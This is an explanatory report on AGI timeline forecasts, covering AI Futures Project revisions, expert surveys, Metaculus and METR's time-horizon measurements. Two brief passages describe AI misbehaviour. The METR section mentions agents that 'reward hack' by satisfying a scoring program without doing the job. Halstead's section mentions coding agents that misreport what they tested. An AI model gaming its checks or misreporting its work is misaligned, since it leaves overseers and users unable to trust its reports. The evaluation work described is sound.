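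Evidence from software suggests that AI skill carries over unevenly from one kind of task to another. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks. He had expected a gap of about four times. On a random selection of the AI companies' internal tasks, horizons are two to three times shorter than on METR's. Models' time horizons can therefore be 40 to 60 times longer on one kind of programming than on another. It would be surprising if the gap between programming and, say, managing suppliers were smaller.

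A shortage of good data counts more against TED-AI than against general agents. TED-AI has to match top experts at virtually everything, including negotiation and strategy, where good data are scarcest. An agent that does most computer tasks needs to be about as good as an ordinary employee at forms, records, spreadsheets and correspondence, and many of those tasks are quite easy to check. The shortage could delay general agents beyond 2029 only if it also held back AI's progress on routine office work.

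### How the dates have moved

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) first became widely known for *AI 2027*, a story describing month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period of rapid self-improvement, had slipped to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

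| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (a slightly stronger coding milestone) |
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 (Automated Coder) | Early 2032 (Automated Coder) |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Automated Coder) | Mid-2030 (Automated Coder) |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (Automated Coder) | January 2030 (Automated Coder) |
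| November 2026 | During 2027 (Superhuman AI Researcher) | During 2027 (Superhuman AI Researcher) |

In December 2025 a new version of the model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old version had, mostly because the forecasters had changed how they modeled AI's effect on research before full automation, and to a lesser extent because of new data. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in response to new AI releases. Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

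Dates for TED-AI are later and vaguer. Lifland's median was January 2035 at the start of 2026, and the April revision moved the group's medians about a year and a half earlier, which put his at roughly mid-2033. In August Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. TED-AI comes after that milestone in the model, so his median for it was no earlier than the end of 2028. Until November, only Kokotajlo's forecast might well have put TED-AI within the three-year window.

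Lifland's spread was even wider in December 2025 than in August, with his 10th percentile for the Automated Coder in mid-2027 and his 90th in 2085.

Part of any change in the series between April and August could reflect a change in the question, because the group only settled in August that its forecasts assume development as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its supplementary material implied some allowance for regulation and other slowdowns, while some authors assumed none.

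### Reality against *AI 2027*

The scenario contained many specific predictions, so the group can compare its pace with that of real progress. If the scenario had a benchmark rising by 30 points in six months and the rise actually took eight, progress on that measure would be 75% as fast as predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) averaged such figures across categories in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and got about 65%. By July, with more data, they had raised this to about 75%. In August the group gave a range of 70 to 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined.

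*AI 2027* places full coding automation at about the start of 2027, roughly 21 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would take 28 months and arrive in the summer of 2027, and at 60% it would take 35 months and arrive in early 2028. Kokotajlo treated this calculation as a fourth method that agreed with the other three, and moved his August date a month earlier because of it.

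The measures varied widely around that average, though. Coding uplift, which matters most to the forecast, was well behind the rest. The group had also lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, so the real trend started from a lower point. Some of its political predictions were wrong too. In the scenario, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group found no sign of this. Its biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

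For over a year, events have moved at three quarters of the speed the scenario predicted. That makes it a good forecast by the standards of the field, and is a reason to take the group's later dates seriously. It is weaker evidence for the group's predictions about the years after full coding automation, because none of those can be checked yet.

### The November revision

On 10 November 2026 the group moved its dates again, by far more than before. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and had guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding progress up to 1.7 times the historical rate. One can get this figure from METR's central estimate of 1.9 times for Anthropic's benchmark scores, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news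 report on the revision, explains that when the group reproduced *AI 2027* in its model, the scenario did not reach that pace until about April 2027. By this measure, progress was about five months ahead of the scenario, after trailing it in August.

All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, so they give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

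| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that reach 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of the uplift gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extension of the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extension of the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

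The earliest date deserves the most suspicion. Less than three months before, even with Kokotajlo's fast inputs, fewer than 4% of the model's runs had reached a pace of 1.7x by November. Keeping only those runs leaves the ones in which AI advances fastest. That is the correct way to update on a solid measurement, but it selects the wrong runs if the 1.7x figure is wrong.

The Chinese report says the public evidence for that figure is limited. Anyone can check the rise in benchmark scores, but the share METR attributes to AI is METR's own guess, and Anthropic redacted most of the material behind it. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a pace of 1.2x in May, the dates moved later. They investigated why their earlier model had been so far off but reached no firm conclusion.

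The last two rows of the table don't depend on the 1.7x, although they rely on Anthropic's account of its own work. They give late 2027 to mid-2028, which seems a safer reading of the evidence than February 2027. But Lifland's August median for the easier coding milestone was January 2030. A shift of at least two years in three months suggests that none of the group's medians should be held very firmly. Mowshowitz, who shares most of the group's assumptions, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028, unless somebody slows development.

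### The authors' own doubts

Lifland mostly worries about unnoticed mistakes. The model behind *AI 2027* predicted its coding milestone for December 2028, while his instinct was 2030. As late as August 2026 he still thought his instinct was better, so he kept adding time to the new model's output. If the November forecast is right, he was adjusting in the wrong direction. He also suspects that labs will run short of good training data where they cannot fully rely on synthetic data, which the model accounts for only crudely.

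In August, Halstead thought the model's forecasts were overconfident. With his inputs, it gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. He is partly concerned about agents' honesty and judgment. A coding agent that writes excellent software but misreports what it has tested needs a person to check it, so uplift may fall below its trend if labs improve honesty more slowly than skill. Clerical agents would have the same problem, perhaps more severely, because fewer people in an ordinary office are trained to spot the errors.

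Kokotajlo trusts the model's forecast of the Automated Coder more than its forecast of what follows. He is skeptical of lists of things AI supposedly can't do, because AI has learned to do so many of them in the past decade. But in December 2025 he acknowledged two plausible limitations, in learning continuously after training and in learning from small amounts of data. The first would affect an accounts department that wants its agent to improve over a year. If continuous learning turns out to be hard, coding could be almost fully automated while many office jobs still need a person who remembers the previous year's work.

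### Greenblatt and the lab leaders

Greenblatt makes his own forecasts and has revised them about as often as the AI Futures Project has. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been a reasonable case for expecting an eight-hour time horizon by the summer of 2025, but that AI had not reached it. He saw somewhat faster progress but no large jump, with the time horizon doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

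In an April 2026 comment on that month's AI Futures Project update, he placed himself close to Lifland, but with an earlier date for the Automated Coder and a later one for TED-AI. That implies an Automated Coder somewhat before mid-2030 and TED-AI some time after 2033. He had first given a different answer in the same discussion, and he admitted that his views weren't very stable. His finding about tasks that are easy to check has since led him to expect faster progress in 2026. It also fits his having a wider gap between the two milestones than Lifland, since it shows AI improving rapidly mainly on those tasks.

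Lab leaders have generally given earlier dates. When *AI 2027* came out, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030. By December 2025, the AI Futures Project was citing Anthropic and OpenAI as having the most extreme dates, such as 2027 and 2028.

Anthropic predicted that what it calls *powerful AI* would arrive by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this as a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, so it resembles TED-AI more than a general office agent. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt credits the company for committing to a date but argues that the prediction will probably fail. He also wishes Anthropic had named intermediate steps, so that outsiders could tell earlier whether it was on track.

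Lab leaders have an interest in sounding optimistic, but they also see models that nobody else can, and their record suggests that this access matters more than skeptics assume. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected too little. Company leaders had expected slightly too much, and what they predicted for the next six months generally took 6 to 18 months. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. If two-year predictions slip in the same proportion as six-month ones, which Todd did not test, that would put the date between 2027 and 2031.

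## The view that they are a decade or more away

Few people who expect a long wait for AGI now expect a very long one. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord recalls that before ChatGPT, having long timelines meant seeing no sign of AGI within 30 years. Many people with long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

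Some of their arguments imply that AI will lack important abilities for years. Others imply only that most workplaces will be slow to use the abilities it has, which could be true even if general agents exist by 2029.

### Ord's broad distribution

Ord's own median estimate for *transformative AI* is 2038. He defines this as AI that is capable of taking over the world and has doubled the rate of scientific and technological progress, a much more demanding threshold than handling most general tasks. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years ahead (2029 to 2126), and he gives about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years.

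Ord thinks nearly everyone's distribution should be about this broad. Smart, well-informed people disagree by decades, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of them are wrong. Many forecasters are also very unsure. Ord reproduces a forecast by Kokotajlo in which the most likely year for AI to match top experts was 2028. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and his 80% interval extended past 2050.

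One way to act on this is to average the forecasts. Suppose three equally credible people put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at 60%, 25% and 5%, and the chance by 2045 at 90%, 70% and 50%. The averages are 30% and 70%, so someone who adopted them would put the median arrival date between those years and give a 30% chance that it will not have arrived by 2045.

This is an argument for uncertainty rather than for a later date. It tends to push a short forecast later only because there are many more possible years after it than before it. It also depends on treating the forecasters as equally credible, but over the past two years the cautious ones have mostly erred in the same direction, according to Todd's comparison. Their views should probably count for somewhat less than Ord's argument suggests, but they should still carry some weight because nobody has a track record on the event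 itself.

### The brilliant beginner

Ord gave a more specific reason for delay in a July interview with Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He compares an AI that has improved itself in a data center until it is extraordinarily intelligent to a brilliant new graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but couldn't yet run Apple. Running Apple takes knowledge of the company's culture, trust built with particular people, and perhaps experience of a business cycle. He guesses that the AI would need six months to 20 years in a job to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Copies could pool their experience and simulations might help, but some of the events they would need to learn from would not have happened yet.

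On this account, AI has to be in use before it can acquire the capability, which reverses the usual order. This would seriously delay TED-AI but hardly affect general agents, since excellent entry-level employees across office jobs can already do much of ordinary computer work. Ord could be right about 2038 even if general agents arrive this decade.

He also doubts that self-improving AI will set off an explosion of progress. Current models may be able to make the many small improvements AI research needs, but he has not yet seen them produce the rare ideas that change a field. Even so, he told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

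### Slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They call AI transformative, but hold that how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects on society more than how fast capabilities improve. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so patients would not get the drugs much sooner unless the trials were reformed too. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which counts electricity and the internet among "normal" technologies.

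This argument is a reason to expect wide use later, but it leaves open when the capability will arrive. Matthew Barnett gave separate estimates for the two in an older discussion, Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. His median was 10 to 15 years, or possibly less, for AI capable enough to make the economy grow by more than 30% a year, and about 20 years or slightly more for the growth itself. He was only 70 to 80% sure that the capability would lead to the growth.

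The evidence on use so far is mixed. According to Todd, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. Most also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Spending has grown much faster than use. Over the six months before July 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose at an annualized rate of 700%, equivalent to growing eightfold in a year. Companies are clearly buying AI quickly, but reorganizing around it takes longer.

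A general agent would remove some of the obstacles, since it needs no special connectors, but it wouldn't shorten a clinical trial or settle who is liable when it pays the wrong supplier.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If the gap is growing, agents could be superb programmers for years before they were acceptable office managers. Few dispute that AI does worse on open-ended tasks, but it is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, argues that no existing test can show whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks or at messy ones, because nobody has a common scale for the two.

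### Wiblin's reasons for a long wait

Wiblin also recorded that episode in July 2026, and he doesn't really expect a long wait himself. The year's evidence had moved his own dates about a year earlier, and he thought fully automated AI research was plausible in 2028. He still saw a very real chance of a wait until the mid-2030s. His reasons were four open questions and a forecast about chips, all of which concern capability.

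| Reason | What happens if things go badly | Would it delay general agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself unaided | Labs keep needing people for some of the research | Indirectly |
| Models may lack abilities that are hard to train, such as original insight or learning from few examples | Progress waits for a new method | Yes, for jobs that need them |
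| Training on checkable tasks may not improve other work much | AI is superhuman at code and mediocre at running a small business | Yes |
| A shortage of chips may hold back automated research | A lab replaces all its staff with AI and its progress merely doubles | Indirectly |
| The supply of chips for AI will grow more slowly after about 2030 | All progress slows | Yes, if they haven't arrived by then |

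The third reason, and the one most relevant to office work, is that the skills models learn in training may not carry over to tasks that are hard to check. Labs train models by letting them attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that pass an automatic check. This method works well for code and mathematics but not for supplier negotiations. If the skills do carry over, more of the same training may be enough. Wiblin says that four years after ChatGPT, outsiders still have very little idea how much they carry over, and that the labs may know but haven't published.

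The chip argument is unusual because it gives a date for the slowdown, around 2030. The world's available computing power has been tripling every year, partly because AI companies have been taking chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones and game consoles. By then they will be using a huge fraction of everything the factories make, so they will have less left to take. The number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. If computing power grew no faster than that, a ninefold increase would take 12 years instead of two. That is too pessimistic, since each generation of chips does more than the last, but even half that slowdown would move forecast dates much later. Forecasts would also give a high chance of arrival before about 2030 and a low chance in each of many years afterward.

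### What AI researchers have predicted

The research organization AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly about when machines will reach human level. Its 2022 survey had about 700 participants from two leading conferences, and the October 2023 survey had 2,778 from six publication venues. In both years it asked about two milestones, which AI Impacts defines as follows:

- *High-level machine intelligence*: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
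- *Full automation of labor*: for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

A prediction-market question about the second milestone, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, gives the medians from three surveys. For the first milestone in the 2023 survey, the table uses the year given in VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, which is one year earlier.

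| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is illogical, because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, so no one had to reconcile the two dates. The word "task" probably makes people think of something like a test item, while "occupation" makes them think of a particular surgeon or judge and how hard she would be to replace. Both definitions concern what machines could do, but some people asked about occupations may well have estimated when employers would actually use the machines.

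The published medians also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, both of which involve judgment. If a respondent gives a 30% chance within 50 years and says nothing about later dates, the year she would reach 50% comes from the curve the analyst chose. A median of 2116 is therefore not evidence that respondents had a considered opinion about the 2110s.

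A newer survey, from December 2024, asked more than 1,000 researchers, among other things, when AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics questions with a million-dollar reward each. Todd reports that their median date was about 2054, slightly later than in 2023, when researchers had said 27 years, or about 2050. OpenAI's solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, came in September 2026, less than two years after the newer survey.

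### The expert panel

For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, as well as about 60 *superforecasters* (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026.

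For this round, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It had to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and if so, when they would agree.

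| | Chance before 2100 | Median year, if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 2047 |

The median date of 2050 assumes that the milestone is reached at all, which is easy to overlook. If there is an 80% chance of reaching it, and half of that falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. Interpolating between the experts' figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

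These dates are much later than the AI Futures Project's, but they are for a much harder test than whether general agents exist. A general agent would fail it if it fell short of the best tenth of tax lawyers or film editors. The panel would also have to notice and agree that an AI had passed, which adds more time. General agents could therefore arrive well before 2050 without contradicting the panel.

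Questions about what the panel will agree on have led to error before. An earlier round described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match. The answers aren't probabilities of the scenarios, since someone certain of slow progress might still answer 80% if she expected a fifth of the panel to choose another. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed this out, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) adds that even the slow scenario was nearly AGI, so people who expected less had no suitable option.

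The experts disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' predictions.

Even so, superforecasters now think AGI by mid-century is much more likely than they did in 2022. In a tournament that year, around 30 of them gave a 1% chance by 2030 and a 20.5% chance by 2050 that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Superforecasters' 2026 answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047. The comparison is loose because the tests for AGI differ, but the new test doesn't look easier to meet.

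### Metaculus

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who enters one, have moved more than the researchers'. Forethought reproduces a graph in which the average predicted wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. An undated summary by Longterm Wiki puts the Metaculus forecast at a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031, compared with a median of 50 years away in 2020.

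Metaculus's long-running question asks when someone will first devise, test and publicly announce a general AI system. A single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell it from a person, and assemble a model car from instructions. It must also reach set scores on tests of academic knowledge and programming. Assembling the car requires a robot, which makes the test harder than being a general agent. The test is also easier in one way, because no part of it resembles weeks of office work. A Metaculus median of 2031 and a LEAP median of 2050 could therefore both be reasonable.

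### Predictions that fell early

People with short timelines reply that AI keeps getting past the obstacles skeptics name. Their favorite example is Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and AI researcher. In October 2025 he called AI agents slop and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying the new coding agents, he compared them to a powerful alien tool and wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer."

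Wiblin credits the change mostly to one model, Claude Opus 4.5. As far as he could tell, it had made no progress on the supposed obstacles, such as learning continuously on the job. It made fewer mistakes at each step, until delegating a well-specified task took less time than doing it. Such an improvement can feel sudden. If the agent's success rate on each of the forty contracts in the sales manager's folder rises from 98% to 99.5%, its chance of getting all forty right rises from 45% to 82%.

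Other forecasts have been passed or nearly reached almost as quickly. In the spring LEAP round, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability would be 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by the following September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

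This record of failed predictions is a reason to be wary of the claim that agents can't do office work until someone invents a new method. It is weaker evidence about how soon agents will do that work, because most of the predictions concerned mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Karpathy's reversal was also about programming.

In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) forecast what AI would manage on both kinds of task by the end of the year, and it scored the forecasts in August. Overall, milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was well ahead of the forecast, but organizing events was only roughly on track. The blog had given AI an 80% chance of being able to plan a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and could not tell whether any agent had done it. It had given AI a 20% chance of being able to plan a wedding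 for 100, which was still far off.

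## Whether the trend in task length can be extended

The best-known evidence that agents are improving quickly is METR's graph of time horizons, which the AI Futures Project also uses to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. Horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and if this continues for a few more years, AI will be completing software tasks that take a skilled person a year.

### How METR measures a time horizon

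*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster. A program scores every attempt, so each task needs a result that a computer can check.

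METR pays skilled people to do the same tasks and times them. They have about five years of experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less affected by one slow attempt than an ordinary average. If three engineers succeed in 60, 90 and 150 minutes and a fourth gives up, the task counts as 93 minutes long.

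Each model then attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a more recent figure of six, and says that reviewers check suspicious runs for *reward hacks*, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the job.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to them, a smooth S-shape that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

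*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the length of the task and *p* is the model's probability of completing it. The fit sets *h* and β to the values that best match the model's runs. With natural logarithms, the equation simplifies to *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). When a task has length *h*, *t*/*h* is 1 and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. With a larger β, the probability of success falls more steeply as task length increases.

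GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported from METR's evaluation. Those two points put β at about 0.81, and the curve then gives these chances of success:

| Length of task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

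A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by the hours a person would need to do them. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can run by itself, but METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. They trusted this slope more than any one model's horizon, because a test with easy tasks makes every model's horizon too long but hardly changes the slope.

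When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. Recent progress was faster than that average, as Greenblatt had already found for 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these horizons from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
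| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. If a model solves most of the longest ones, METR can't tell at what task length its success rate would fall to half. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged the model roughly on trend and thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

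METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main results: recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

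Forty hours is therefore a round number, but it fits the older measurements. Going from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026 takes 4.1 doublings, or one every 3.1 months, although the two horizons come from different task suites.

### A forecast that the trend overtook

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence and now works at METR, forecast how long AI time horizons would be by the end of the year. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and extending that trend gave somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up, so she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

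Seven weeks later, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated the time horizon of the newly released Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that number literally, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in METR's suite at least some of the time, including four reliably. Her new guess was that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

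Astra then reached about 40 hours, the 80th percentile of her original forecast, with almost four months of the year left. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best horizon at the end of December would be about 85 hours, three and a half times her January median and a little below her March guess.

Cotra knew the data well and had deliberately adjusted upward, but she still assumed too long a doubling time. She started from the average since 2019 and moved only part of the way toward the recent pace. If she had assumed a doubling every four months from Opus 4.5's release, she would have forecast about 50 hours.

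### From a working week to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a 40-hour week, so the horizon has to double about 5.6 more times to reach that length. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 20 months from Astra's release in September 2026, until mid-2028. At seven months per doubling, close to the long-run average, it would take a little over three years, until around the start of 2030.

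As with coding uplift, an error in the starting point would matter less than an error in the rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference in speed between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the fast rate. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the doubling time itself could be wrong.

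It is hard to know which rate to use. Epoch AI also found that AI progress had accelerated, but the three measures that showed it were mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A new training method can produce a burst of progress that later fades. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown in its data, but points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so the data can't be used to tell where a ceiling might be. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI's help with AI research could compound, in which case even 3.6 months may be too slow.

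The original forecast by Kwa and colleagues now looks too slow. They extended the 2025 trend and expected a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. From 40 hours, one month is about two doublings away. It would arrive in spring 2027 at the fast rate and in late 2027 at the slower, long-run rate, both before their range begins. The fast rate seems the better guide for the next year, but there is little reason to be confident in either rate after that.

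### Requiring 80% success

Few employers would give a year's work to someone with a 50% chance of failing. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, a gap of about 2.5 doublings. If Astra has the same gap, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about nine months to the forecast at the fast doubling rate and 17 months at the slow one.

The gap was wider for Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon, a difference of 3.4 doublings. Its 50% horizon was twice GPT-5.2's, but its 80% horizon was only four minutes longer.

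| A 2,000-hour horizon at | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| 80% success, with GPT-5's gap | February 2029 | May 2031 |
| 80% success, with Opus 4.6's gap | May 2029 | December 2031 |

The larger gap may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals are wide. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and that the two were growing at almost exactly the same rate. If the growth rates still match, requiring higher reliability delays the date by a fixed amount. If the 80% horizon has started to grow more slowly than the 50% horizon, the delay will increase with each new model.

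Some jobs need a success rate much higher than 80%. An office can use an agent that gets four out of five reports right if somebody reads them all, but it can't run payroll with that error rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on the method. For example, METR's logistic curve would give GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests instead that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. On that assumption, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be two minutes, even though its 50% horizon is the same under both methods.

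### What a year-long task is

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. By the same reasoning, the sales manager's folder of forty contracts is a task of a few minutes done forty times. Most office work is like this, and many clerks go a whole year without a task that takes them more than a week, so a general agent may never need a 2,000-hour horizon.

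Cotra makes a similar argument about big software projects. An hour spent debugging one failing test can't be usefully divided, because each step depends on everything before it. A month's work is quite easy to divide, and several years' work is always divided among a team. If nearly all long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the tasks. From Astra's 40 hours, an 80-hour horizon at 80% success is about 3.5 doublings away. Agents would reach it in September 2027 at the fast rate and a year later at the slow one.

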